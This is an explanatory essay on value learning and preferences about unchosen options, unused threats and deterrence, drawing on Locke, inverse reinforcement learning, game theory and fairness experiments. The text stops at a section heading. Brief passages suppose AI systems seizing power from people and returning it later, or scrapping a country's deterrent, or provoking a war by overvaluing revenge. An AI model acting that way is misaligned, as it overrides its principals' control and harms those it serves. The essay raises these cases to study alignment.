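# Preferences about what does not happen: unused threats, unchosen options and the learning of human values

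## Outcomes, options and plans: what a value learner looks at

Value learning uses a person's behaviour, answers or comparisons to infer what they want, so that an AI system can act on it. It is part of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The usual methods work from things that happen, such as the route a driver took or the reply a user preferred. But some of what people want concerns things that do not happen. A government can want to have a threat of retaliation that it never carries out, and a diner who always orders the soup can still want the other dishes to be on the menu.

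In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke describes a man who is carried into a room while asleep and locked in with a person he has longed to see. He wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Suppose too that he never tries the handle, and so never learns that the door is locked. Locke thinks nobody will doubt that the man stays voluntarily, even though he is not at liberty to leave. Locke wanted to distinguish willing a thing from having the power to do otherwise, two ideas that people confuse. A paralysed man who prefers to sit still is in the same position, because he sits willingly even though he could not get up.

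Locke used the example to explain what liberty is, but it becomes an example about preferences if someone asks the man afterwards whether he would rather the door had been unlocked. A camera in the room would have recorded the same evening either way, yet most people would care whether the door was locked. Part of the reason is practical, since a fire might have broken out or the conversation might have become unpleasant. But many would still mind after learning that there was no fire and that they never wished to leave. An AI system that judged only by the recording would have no reason to unlock the door.

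### From behaviour to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each state of the world. An algorithm then searches for the policy that collects the most reward. A policy is a full plan for what the agent would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

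A value learner's input is a set of trajectories, which are records of alternating states and actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows the demonstrator's whole policy as input. A policy contains much more information, including what Locke's man would do if the conversation soured, which can't be read from a trajectory of a pleasant evening.

Next comes an assumption about the person. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour. The commonest assumption in later work is milder, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*: people tend towards the better option and sometimes miss it. The model, called Boltzmann rationality, is

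P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

where P(c) is the probability of making choice c, E[U(c)] is the utility the person expects from it, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Take two options worth 1 and 0. With β at zero the person chooses at random. With β at 1 they take the better option about 73% of the time, and with β at 5 more than 99% of the time.

The output is a reward function, usually a formula with adjustable parameters. The learner looks for the parameters that best explain the observed behaviour, and engineers can then train a policy on the result. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that the problem is ill-posed, because several reward functions can lead to the same optimal policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

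Training from human feedback, in which people compare a system's outputs and an algorithm fits a reward function to their judgments, makes much the same assumptions about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace both methods to rational choice theory, which in its standard form assigns a single number to each outcome and treats choosing as pursuing higher numbers. They reject this as an account of human values, but Li (2026) finds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment strategies still tend to treat preferences as values in concrete form.

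Locke's room is a hard case for this procedure. At every step of the evening's trajectory, the state is "in the room" and the action is "talk". If the state description omits the lock, the locked evening and the open one produce identical data. This is an extreme case of a common problem with demonstrations, which is that the model's features leave out things the demonstrator cared about.

Adding an entry for the lock helps only to a limited extent. Suppose the learner lists two options when the door is open, staying and leaving, and only one when it is locked. With one option on the list, the formula gives staying a probability of 1 whatever the man wants, so the locked evening isn't even evidence that he likes the company. A better learner would also model his beliefs. Since he stays while thinking he can leave, it would infer that he probably likes the company. But he never chose between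 a locked room and an open one, so the evening gives no direct evidence of whether he minds the lock.

In principle, more data could supply that choice. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah 2018) considers a learner with unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from people placed in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives. The aim is "ambitious" because the system should learn what people care about well enough to do better for them than they would do for themselves, whereas much inverse reinforcement learning aims only to match them. Such a learner could observe the man on an evening that goes badly, or offer him both rooms and see which he takes. But if the utility function cannot depend on whether the door is locked, the learner has to explain his preference for the open room by something else, such as a fear of fire.

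### Four things a utility function can rank

The designer of a utility function has to decide what it assigns numbers to. The table lists four candidates and shows how each treats Locke's two rooms.

| The function ranks | What it takes in | Locked room and open room |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | How matters stand at the end | Equal, once the man is safely home |
| Histories | Everything that happened on the way | Different only if the history records the lock |
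| Option sets | The alternatives the person had, along with the one taken | Different: {stay} against {stay, leave} |
| Policies | Plans for every situation, reached or not | The same plan, "leave if the talk turns dull", would work in only one room |

Alignment writers have argued most openly about the step from final outcomes to histories. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) discusses a stock example of irrational preference: a restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for pineapple, another cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up eating, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

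Byrnes wanted to allow for a more serious preference of this kind, that humans remain in control of AI systems. He argues that no ranking of future states captures it. The nearest substitute is that humans *end up* in control, and an AI could meet that condition by taking power from people now and returning it much later. He proposes an AI that scores each plan twice, once for its results and once for how well it fits the idea of humans staying in control. One commenter on the post pointed out that earlier papers on AI shutdown had already used reward functions over histories, so the proposal was less new than it looked. Another told Byrnes to write "the humans remain in control" as mathematics in a toy environment before expecting it to work. That seems a fair demand, and it applies to every preference discussed here.

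Preferences over histories also create a problem for the learner. Byrnes cites an earlier argument of Shah's that any behaviour can be optimal for an agent with preferences over whole histories. Whatever the pizza customer does, some such preference would explain it. A learner that allows for every possible preference over histories can therefore explain everything it sees but rule out very little.

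Histories may also fail to capture what Locke's man lacks, which is the ability to leave. Suppose the door is unlocked but a guard sits outside all evening, and nobody comes to the door. An ordinary record of events would be the same whether the guard would have stopped the man or let him through. Whether a sufficiently detailed physical record would contain the difference depends on what "could have left" means, which philosophers dispute.

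Option sets address this because they list what was open to the person. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) compares option sets by the freedom of choice they offer, and asks whether that freedom has intrinsic value, meaning value beyond any effect on which outcome results. He sets aside a rival view, found in some versions of liberalism, that what matters is legal permission to choose. On that view, a man with every right to leave a room would have what matters even if the door had jammed. A value learner has to settle which view to use, since the two can imply opposite conclusions about the same room.

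Policies include the most things that never happen. A person may want to be someone who would return a lost wallet, even if they never find one. People can also have preferences about an AI system's policy. *Policy Alignment* (Demski, 2018) proposes choosing the AI's actions using the human's beliefs as well as the human's utility function. In its examples, the AI knows that utility function perfectly, but if it pursues the function using its own beliefs, it can still act differently from how the human would want it to. Learning exactly how a person ranks outcomes is therefore not enough to tell which plan they would approve.

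### A game with an unused branch

With two parties involved, plans for situations that never arise can decide what does happen. Game theorists show this with a game tree, a diagram in which each fork is a decision by one player and each tip is a way for the game to end. A blackmail case that Schwarz (2018) discusses in *On Functional Decision Theory* makes a very small tree:

- The blackmailer keeps quiet. The game ends and the secret is safe.
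- The blackmailer demands money.
  - The victim pays.
  - The victim exposes the blackmailer, which ruins the blackmailer and hurts the victim more than paying would.

The victim likes silence best, paying next and exposure least. The blackmailer likes being paid best, then silence, then exposure.

An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. This tree has two equilibria in which each player follows a fixed plan. In the first, the blackmailer demands and the victim would pay. The blackmailer would lose money by keeping quiet, and the victim would do worse by exposing the blackmailer. In the second, the blackmailer keeps quiet and the victim would expose any blackmailer who made a demand. The blackmailer would be ruined by switching to demanding, and the victim would gain nothing by switching to paying because no demand is ever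 made.

In that quiet equilibrium, the branch after the demand is off-path, meaning that play never reaches it when both sides follow their policies. Yet the blackmailer makes no demand because of what the victim would do in that branch. Schwarz argues that a victim known to be irrational enough to fight back would be better off, because the blackmailer would leave them alone. Whether a rational victim could make such a threat believable is an old problem in deterrence theory.

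In the quiet equilibrium, a learner sees two people and no demand, as it would if there were no secret or if the second person were honest. If the victim truthfully ranks the three endings for it, the learner also finds out that they prefer paying to exposure. Now suppose the learner handles the victim's correspondence, with instructions to pick the best available ending whenever a message arrives. It will pay if it receives a demand, and a blackmailer who works this out will send one. The victim then loses the protection they had, even though the ranking was correct throughout.

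### Two ways to depend on what does not happen

The blackmail victim and Locke's man both care about a branch nobody takes, but for different reasons. The victim's readiness to fight back is useful because it affects what the blackmailer does. If the blackmailer died yesterday and nobody else knows the secret, the victim can drop the plan and lose nothing. Locke's man may want the open door even if it changes nobody's behavior. So one test is to hold everyone else's behavior fixed and ask whether the person still cares about the unused branch.

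Real cases often mix the two. A host who knows that the guest can leave may be more polite, so the option to leave is also a mild deterrent. The option can also be useful to the guest regardless of how the host behaves, because the guest may have a change of mind. The test removes the deterrent effect but not this second benefit, so a person who passes it does not necessarily value choice for its own sake.

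This distinction determines what needs to change in a value learner. In the blackmail case, the learner can keep the victim's preferences as a ranking of three endings. Its mistake was to pick the best ending after each message instead of comparing whole policies, taking into account how the blackmailer would respond to each. A better model of other people, together with a rule for choosing between policies, can in principle correct this. But if Locke's man values the open door for itself, better prediction will not help, because the learner's ranking leaves out something he values. The function it uses to rank outcomes must also include his options, or something that represents them.

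The two cases also differ in what can serve as a substitute. In the blackmail case, a bluff protects the victim as well as a real intention would, provided the blackmailer believes it. Destroying the blackmailer's evidence would protect the victim just as well. Locke's man already believes that he can leave, although he is locked in. If he cares about having the option, this belief is no substitute for it, and a system that kept him locked in and content would not be giving him what he cares about.

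*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives an example in which the missing option is harder to see than a locked door. A powerful AI predicts that a person will earn 999,750 dollars if left alone. Its target is for them to have at least a million, so it gives them 250 dollars, and they earn the rest. Yudkowsky asks how much of their own strength the person has used. The AI supplied only 0.025% of the money, but it would have made up any shortfall. If the person had stayed in bed all year, it would have given them the full million. The person therefore lost the power to end up with less, though they had no wish to use it. A learner that compared bank balances would detect only a small gain.

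People may want such powers only as a safeguard. Shah raises this possibility in the discussion under his post, suggesting that people who say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation might be better off letting an AI argue with them about their values. Wei Dai, the commenter he was answering, agreed that he wanted autonomy only because he did not know how to let an AI influence his values safely, and said he might well allow it if he did know. Someone like that has a preference about outcomes and a reasonable distrust of machines, but another person who asks for autonomy could mean that the choice should stay with them however good the machine became.

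A learner that mistakes the second person for the first will respect their choices only until it judges itself trustworthy. The opposite mistake leaves the first person without help they would have accepted. As Shah puts it, any learner needs a model of the mistakes people make, so that it can tell a value from an error. Stuart Armstrong argues that a system cannot learn the mistakes and the values together from behaviour without further assumptions. Those assumptions have to settle, among other things, whether a wish for choice counts as a value or a mistake.

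## Threats that work by never being carried out

A blackmail victim's readiness to fight back protects them only if the blackmailer thinks the victim is likely enough to do it. The likelihood needed depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. A game with the same structure illustrates this with numbers. A challenger chooses whether to attack or refrain. After an attack, a defender chooses whether to retaliate or yield. The table gives the payoffs for each pair of plans, with the challenger's first.

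| | Defender plans to yield | Defender plans to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger refrains | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Challenger attacks | 5, −5 | −10, −10 |

An attack that meets no resistance moves 5 from the defender to the challenger. Retaliation leaves both at −10, so a defender who retaliates is worse off than one who yields.

Two pairs of fixed plans are equilibria. In one, the challenger attacks and the defender yields. The challenger would give up 5 by refraining, and the defender would lose another 5 by retaliating. In the other, the challenger refrains because the defender plans to retaliate. Attacking would take the challenger from 0 to −10, and the defender gets 0 under either plan because no attack comes.

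In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which game theorists call subgame perfection. A subgame is a decision together with everything that can follow it. To pass the test, the players' policies must form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In a small game one can check this by backward induction, starting from the last decision. Here the defender decides last. After an attack, yielding is worth −5 and retaliating −10, so the defender yields. The challenger foresees this and attacks. Only the equilibrium in which the challenger attacks and the defender yields passes the test, because a defender who planned to retaliate would have no reason to do so after an attack.

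Backward induction assumes that the challenger is certain the defender will do whatever pays best at the time. Suppose instead that the challenger puts the chance of retaliation at p. On average an attack is then worth

5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

and this beats refraining only if p is below 1/3. A challenger who puts the chance at 20% expects to gain 2 and attacks. One who puts it at 40% expects to lose 1 and stays at home. A defender who would probably yield can therefore still be safe. The threshold moves with the stakes: if an unresisted attack were worth 20 to the challenger, the chance of retaliation would have to reach 2/3 to remove the temptation.

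### Three ways to misread the defender

Suppose the defender is a small country that hands its defence to an AI, and the AI has to work out what the country wants.

The AI might look at outcomes. The records show decades of peace and yearly spending on a weapon that nobody has ever fired. Peace without that spending ranks above peace with it, so the AI scraps the weapon. The country can now only yield, so p falls to zero and the challenger attacks. The AI ranked the outcomes correctly, but it wrongly assumed that the challenger would keep holding back once the weapon was gone.

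The AI might ask the country what it would want done after an attack, and treat the honest answer, "yield", as a standing instruction. Once the challenger finds out, the threat fails, as the blackmail victim's did. This can happen even if the AI controls only part of the defence. Suppose an attack would hit one of four bases at random, and the AI runs three while a vengeful general runs the fourth. The chance of retaliation is then 1/4, and an attack is worth 1.25 to the challenger.

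Or the AI might copy what the country does, including announcing that it will retaliate and rehearsing how. The AI can explain this behavior by a ranking of outcomes only if it assumes that the country values revenge. Without that value, retaliating scores 5 lower than yielding, so revenge must be worth more than 5. An AI that acts on this ranking will retaliate against an attacker who never knew of the threat, or after an accidental attack, when there is nothing left to deter. The rehearsals also set no upper limit on the value of revenge. If the AI sets it at 12, being attacked and retaliating scores 2, which is better than peace, so the AI would do best by provoking a war.

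The country actually likes peace best, yielding next and retaliation least, and it wants the challenger to expect retaliation. Decades of peace fit these preferences and a desire for revenge equally well.

### Throwing away the option to yield

If a threat fails Selten's test because yielding is tempting, one remedy is to make yielding impossible. The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of commitment central to the theory of conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) credits Schelling and other theorists with pointing out that someone trying to deter another person can gain by being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. For example, a blackmail victim who cannot receive letters cannot give in to a threat sent by letter.

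Suppose the defender in the game destroys its means of yielding before the challenger moves, and the challenger sees it do so. The defender can then only retaliate if attacked, so the challenger refrains. This passes Selten's test because the defender no longer has a better option than retaliating. The defender's payoff rises from −5 to 0, so removing the option would be worthwhile even if doing so reduced its payoff by up to 5.

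Locke's man in the locked room would want the option to leave even if he never used it, while the defender wants to lose the option to surrender. An AI that always restored any option its user had lost would be right to unlock the door but badly wrong to give the defender back the power to surrender. To tell these cases apart, it would have to know how losing the option affects other people's behaviour.

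A commitment does not have to remove the option physically. Kavka mentions that a defender can hand control to two kinds of "retaliation-agent": people known to be eager to punish the offence, and machines programmed to retaliate automatically. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), adds that a defender might pretend to intend retaliation, make others fear uncontrolled rage, or leave them unsure what would happen. Uncertainty can be enough because a one-in-three chance of retaliation keeps the game's challenger at home.

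### Intending what it would be wrong to do

Some defenders have no machine to hand the decision to and are bad at bluffing, so they must sincerely intend to retaliate. Kavka asked what morality implies for them, and his main example is a nuclear power, N. N believes that only the threat of retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack. It is confident that a sincere threat will work, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N also knows that if the attack came anyway, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy humanity.

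Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation and defines it by four conditions. The defender probably has to intend a harmful sanction against innocent people to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence. The intention would very likely prevent the offence. The sanction would do about as much harm as the offence, or less. And carrying out the sanction would be wrong. Kavka then assumes that when a disaster involving serious injustice is at stake, one should do what has the best expected results, provided this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He restricts the assumption in this way so that even people who believe in absolute prohibitions might accept it.

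It follows that N should form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts the principle, which Kavka finds in writers from Abelard to Kant, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He thinks the principle seems obvious because intentions normally matter only through the acts they lead to. A deterrent intention also affects other people directly, and if it succeeds, there is never an occasion to act on it.

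The most useful part of Kavka's argument for inferring N's values is the distinction between wanting to do something and wanting to intend to do it. People normally form an intention because they want the act or something it leads to. N wants the intention for its effect on the enemy, and accepts some risk of having to act on it. Kavka points out that N may strongly want not to retaliate and have no desire to do so. An AI that inferred from N's sincere threat that N wants revenge would overlook this possibility.

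Kavka then argues that a fully rational and good agent cannot form the intention to retaliate, even when it ought to. Such an agent could pledge to retaliate, but an intention has to rest on the agent's own view of the reasons for the act, and this agent knows that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive. A vengeful person can form the intention. So it may be right for a good person to try to become worse, for instance by entering a re-education programme that will leave them wanting revenge. In Kavka's reverse case, someone who is already vengeful would do wrong by reforming. If he is right, an AI that helped people overcome their vindictiveness could leave them open to attack.

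One objection is that bluffing would work better than trying to corrupt oneself. Kavka concedes that bluffing is usually promising and that real cases of the kind he defines are therefore few. But he notes that a defender can do both at once. If the disaster is large enough, even a slightly better chance of preventing it justifies trying both.

### Gauthier's defence of retaliation

The philosopher David Gauthier denied that it can be rational to intend an act but irrational to perform it. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) sets out the beginning of his argument. In some situations an agent does best by intending an action but would not do best by performing it. Gauthier holds that the intention is rational because having it serves the agent best. He concludes that the act is rational too, so if it was rational to adopt the policy of retaliating, it is rational to retaliate.

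*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) develops the reasoning with a story about promises, adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and a neighbour's in two weeks. Both do better if they harvest together, but the neighbour won't help first without expecting help in return. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping once his own crops are in. If he decides each action by what will be best for him from then on, he knows he will not help, so he cannot sincerely say that he will. He is also a poor liar, so the neighbour sees this, and both harvest alone.

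Gauthier concludes that the farmer is mistaken about what he has reason to do, and that he should compare whole courses of action that he can choose in advance. The most profitable course would be to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but nobody can choose that course in advance, because giving a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and this gives him a reason to turn up at the neighbour's field.

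The same reasoning may not support carrying out a threat. A farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had harvested alone, but a defender who retaliates ends up at −10, when it could have had −5 by never making the threat. Gauthier seems to have changed his mind about this. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory treats it as rational to keep assurances and to carry out deterrent threats, while his 1994 theory covers only assurances.

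In the 1984 version of his argument, Gauthier charged that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis replies that he can, because forming an intention and acting on it are two acts, done on different days, and must be judged separately. He holds that it is right to form the intention today and would be wrong to retaliate tomorrow. He finds it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one.

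In a footnote, Lewis raises a better argument for Gauthier's side. To implant an intention in yourself, you would have to implant a desire to carry it out, so acting on it would satisfy a desire you have. Lewis answers that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because it would satisfy one implanted desire that conflicts with everything else the person wants. A value learner needs the same distinction. Someone who had gone through Kavka's re-education programme would sincerely say they wanted revenge, and the AI would have to decide whether to serve that desire or the purposes for which they had acquired it.

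Brams and Kilgour, who apply game theory to superpower conflict, object on more practical grounds that Gauthier's calculations are sensible only if some earlier commitment ensures that the threats will be carried out. Without that commitment, the defender's belief in Gauthier's theory deters the challenger only if the challenger believes that the defender accepts the theory and will still accept it the day after an attack.

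Lewis also thought that philosophers were wrong to apply the paradox to United States nuclear policy, an application he called "completely bogus". A case is paradoxical only if the defender needs to intend retaliation and retaliating would be useless, and deterrence can work in other ways. The paradox is still a useful test for a value learner, which has to choose some rule for what to do after a threat fails. An AI that follows Lewis's verdict and refuses to retaliate won't deter anyone who can predict it, while one that reliably retaliates will sometimes do so when its owners would by then strongly object.

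### Anger as a commitment device

Anger does for ordinary people roughly what Kavka's re-education programme would do on purpose. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions can guarantee threats and promises, and his fellow economist Robert Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). One of Frank's examples is a man whose briefcase is worth less than the working day he would lose by taking a thief to court. A thief can steal it safely if he expects the man to calculate, but will leave it alone if he expects him to become furious and prosecute even at a loss. The man benefits from being unable to control his temper, usually without ever having to become angry.

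A temper deters thieves only if they can tell who has one. Frank argued that emotions show in faces and voices in ways that people find hard to control, so observers can often tell real anger from a performance. If everyone could fake anger perfectly, thieves would ignore it, and it would only lead to expensive days in court. A reputation for revenge can partly replace these signals, but people have to build one by taking revenge a few times, even when it leaves them worse off.

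Acting on the anger that makes a threat believable can also harm the wrong people. Lewis thinks vengefulness is inseparable from loving one's country and taking its enemies as one's own, and he would not despise soldiers merely for being vengeful. But he objects that a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union would fall mostly on people who obeyed its rulers out of fear and were already their victims.

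For value learning, Frank and Hirshleifer's account makes the revenge reading harder to dismiss. Kavka's N wants only to deter, but the man with the briefcase may sincerely want the thief punished for its own sake. Natural selection or upbringing could have given him that desire because it deters thieves, even if he never thinks about deterrence. An AI that told him his anger was really a security measure would be describing where the desire came from, and could still be wrong about what he wants now.

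### A value or a decision procedure?

Someone who acts on a threat or promise after the benefit has gone may value the act itself, or may decide in a way that makes them follow through on useful policies. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on a rationality forum, examines these two explanations using a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, will rescue the traveller only if it predicts that they will hand over one cent after recovering. Only travellers who pay survive, although they have nothing more to gain by the time they pay.

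The post compares two theories of why a survivor pays. In the first, the survivor's utility function gives weight to Omega's having the cent. In the second, survivors care only about themselves but use a decision procedure that lets them survive situations like this one. The post calls the theories "observationally equivalent" and prefers the second because it doesn't require the survivor to care about Omega. It then applies the same comparison to parents who care for their children, who might have selfish utility functions and a decision procedure that survived natural selection. The post insists that this is no insult to parents, whose behaviour would be the same under either theory.

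The first commenter would put everything in the utility function. On this view, natural selection gave people an ordinary way of deciding, a dislike of breaking promises, and body language that makes them bad liars. A hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver sees that the promise is probably honest, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money. The commenter allows that AIs might need a new decision theory but doesn't think we need one to explain human morality.

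The commenter's argument doesn't cover the post's version of the case, in which Omega and the traveller never speak. This traveller has made no promise, so a dislike of breaking promises would not make them pay. The post's argument is also incomplete, because its theories are equivalent only for the payment itself. A person who valued Omega's having a cent would send it one even without having been rescued, while a self-interested person with the clever procedure would not.

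We can tell whether a defender who threatens to retaliate values revenge or is following a useful policy by asking whether they would still want to retaliate if it had no effect on anyone else's behaviour. Applying this test may take an unusual situation or a carefully worded question.

Schwarz would design agents by changing their values rather than their decision procedure. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's theory that an agent should choose by asking what would follow if the theory itself recommended each option. Under this theory, a blackmail victim should not pay, because victims who don't pay are less likely to receive demands. Schwarz imagines a victim who could escape ruin by paying one dollar and who will face no future blackmailers. He thinks refusing would be insane, because it is too late for the victim to avoid being blackmailed.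 To build an agent that blackmailers leave alone, he would give an agent with an ordinary decision procedure some pride, so that it preferred taking the blackmailer down to paying.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. Yudkowsky and Soares judge the policy before anyone knows whether a demand will come, while Schwarz judges the payment once the demand has been made. He adds that even over whole lifetimes, which theory does better depends on the circumstances, since someone might set out to punish people who use Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Pride has a drawback too, because Schwarz's proud agent would still refuse the blackmailer in the one-dollar case. If its pride made it really prefer exposure to paying, an outsider could no longer call the refusal a mistake.

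An AI assistant acting for a proud person needs to know why they refuse to give in to blackmail. If they value standing up to blackmailers for its own sake, the assistant should refuse demands even when refusing deters nobody. If they just want to discourage blackmail, it should refuse only while others can predict that it will.

### What the policy costs when deterrence fails

In the game as first described, a defender whose threat is believed loses nothing, because nobody attacks. Suppose the challenger attacks anyway with probability e, perhaps because a general disobeys orders or the challenger has misjudged the defender. A defender who always retaliates then loses 10 with probability e, or 10e on average. A defender known to yield is certain to be attacked and loses 5. Retaliating is therefore the better policy as long as e is below 1/2. If 5% of challengers cannot be deterred, a defender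 who always retaliates loses 0.5 on average, compared with 5 for one who yields.

The margin is wide only because retaliation in this game is no more than twice as bad for the defender as yielding. If the defender lost 1,000 by retaliating, as it might in a nuclear exchange, the policy would be worthwhile only if e were below 1 in 200. A defender can reduce its average loss by retaliating only some of the time. A 40% chance of retaliation still deters a challenger who knows that chance, and it lowers the average loss from 10e to 7e. But the threat is more likely to fail if the challenger underestimates the chance.

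False alarms make things worse. Say that with probability f the defender mistakes a peaceful day for an attack and strikes, which again costs each side 10. The defender's average loss becomes

10e + 10(1 − e)f

and the challenger's reasons change as well. Refraining used to be worth 0 to the challenger and is now worth −10f, since staying at home no longer guarantees peace. An attack therefore pays whenever p is below (1 + 2f)/3. With a 10% chance of a false alarm, the threshold rises from about 33% to 40%. A twitchy defender needs a more believable threat than a calm one to get the same protection.

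DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* gives a reason to doubt that e will shrink as advanced AIs become better at predicting each other, even if they can make fully credible commitments that depend on each other's plans. If two AIs, Alice and Bob, are dividing a resource, Bob could inspect Alice's commitment before making his own, which would help him avoid a clash. But Alice can foresee this and commit to demanding more if Bob looks first, because he would then probably give way. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking. If Alice reasons in the same way, they may lock in demands that cannot both be met.

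In the deterrence game, the equivalent is a challenger that commits to attacking before it learns the defender's policy. No threat can influence it after that, and a defender committed to retaliation loses the 10. DiGiovanni does not think such conflict is inevitable. He argues that equilibrium requires each side to have correct beliefs about the other's policy, but bargaining can reward an AI for staying ignorant. An AI that adopts a threat on its owner's behalf should therefore include the loss from carrying it out in its estimate, however intelligent the other side is.

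### Punishing an offer for the offer not made

Economists have good evidence that people give up money to punish others, and that how much they punish depends on what the other person could have done instead. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used small versions of the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide 10 points, and the responder either accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. In each version the proposer chose between only two offers. One was always 8/2 (8 points for the proposer and 2 for the responder), and the other varied from game to game.

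| The other offer available to the proposer | Share of responders rejecting 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | about 44% |
| 2/8 | about 27% |
| 8/2 (so no real choice) | about 18% |
| 10/0 | about 9% |

In every row, rejecting 8/2 loses the responder 2 points and the proposer 8. Yet the rejection rates differ by a factor of almost five, when they would be equal if people cared only about the final points. Responders minded 8/2 most when the proposer had passed over an equal split. They minded it less when the only alternative would have left the proposer with 2, and hardly at all when it would have left the proposer with nothing.

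About 18% rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice, so the division itself also bothered people. In the working-paper version, Falk and colleagues conclude that models with only intentions or only the distribution of points fail, and that the data fit models with both. A utility function for these responders has to take the unchosen offer as an input.

*Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) reports a different experiment by the same economists, which removed the other player's choice. Two players started with 12 points each. Player A could take up to 6 points from player B or give B up to 6, which the experimenter tripled. B could then reward A or spend points to punish A, and each point spent on punishment reduced A's total by three. Before learning what A had done, B had to state a response to every possible move, so the experimenters recorded B's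 whole policy, including the responses to moves that A never made.

In one condition, A chose the move. In the other, the experimenter decided it by throwing two ten-sided dice in front of B, using probabilities copied from people's choices in an earlier study. B's responses were much weaker when the dice decided. About 30% of the Bs then acted entirely selfishly, neither rewarding nor punishing A, whereas none did when A had chosen. A referee cautioned that people might get angry at dice only when they actually suffer a bad throw, in which case asking for responses in advance would exaggerate the difference.

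These results support only part of the revenge reading. Many people want to punish even when they have to give something up to do it and can't get the lost points back. But they want to punish someone's choice much more than the loss itself. An AI that assumed its owner wanted to retaliate after any loss of a given size would retaliate for accidents that the owner would forgive.

The rejection rates are much weaker evidence about deterrence, because a rejected offer is a threat carried out, and deterrence would show up in the unfair offers that proposers decided not to make. We can still calculate whether rejection was common enough to make offering 8/2 a bad bet. In the game with the 5/5 alternative, suppose an equal split is always accepted. Offering 8/2 then pays only if the chance of rejection is below 3/8, or 37.5%. The actual rate was 44%, so a proposer who knew it would have done slightly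 better to offer 5/5. In the game with the 2/8 alternative, 8/2 was still much the better bet, since it would have paid unless three quarters of responders rejected it. The rejection rates don't show whether any proposer held back for this reason.

They also do not show that responders were trying to deter anyone. *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) compared an ordinary ultimatum game with one in which proposers never learned how responders had reacted. Rejection rates stayed high in the second game, even though rejections there could not teach proposers anything. This looks like resistance to unfairness for its own sake. Rates were higher still in the ordinary game, which Abbink and colleagues attribute to responders building a reputation for toughness as a group. They also found that frequent rejections in the ordinary game taught proposers to behave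 better. Both motives therefore seem to be at work, though most of the punishment remained when it could not deter.

*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* (2012) reports that people who rejected unfair offers were no more likely than others to be generous or cooperative in three other games. Their answers to later questions suggested that they were refusing to let someone impose an inferior status on them. If so, a responder who turns down 2 points may care little about fairness in general but a lot about not being someone others can treat that way. That is a preference about a policy, and an AI that recorded only the lost points would treat the rejection as a mistake.

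## Experiments on whether people value having a choice

Watching Locke's man stay in the locked room can't show whether he minds the lock. Economists and psychologists have studied such cases by offering people a choice at a price, or offering to choose for them, and seeing what they give up. They want to measure the choice premium, c, the amount a person would give up to choose an option rather than be given the same option.

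Plenty of people will pay to choose. The difficulty is showing that they aren't paying for something else. Take a diner who pays an extra euro to order for herself instead of leaving it to the waiter. She may expect him to bring a dish she likes less. She may want to learn what else the kitchen makes, or believe that she is a better judge of fish than he is. All of these are reasons to expect a better dinner, now or next time. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, writes the value of a right to decide as a sum:

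value of the right = instrumental value + intrinsic value

The instrumental value of the right to choose is how much more the person values their favourite option than what they would expect to get without the right. If the diner values her favourite dish at 20 euros and expects the waiter to bring one she values at 19.50, then 50 cents of her extra euro is for the better dish and the remaining 50 cents is c. An experimenter who overlooked the instrumental value would attribute the whole euro to c.

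An experiment therefore has to hold fixed the outcome, what the person learns by choosing, how good they think they are at choosing, and the effort it takes. Unlike the other three, effort usually makes having a choice less attractive, so someone who finds choosing tiring may turn down a choice they would otherwise value. Some experiments control for these factors much better than others.

### Paying to stay in control

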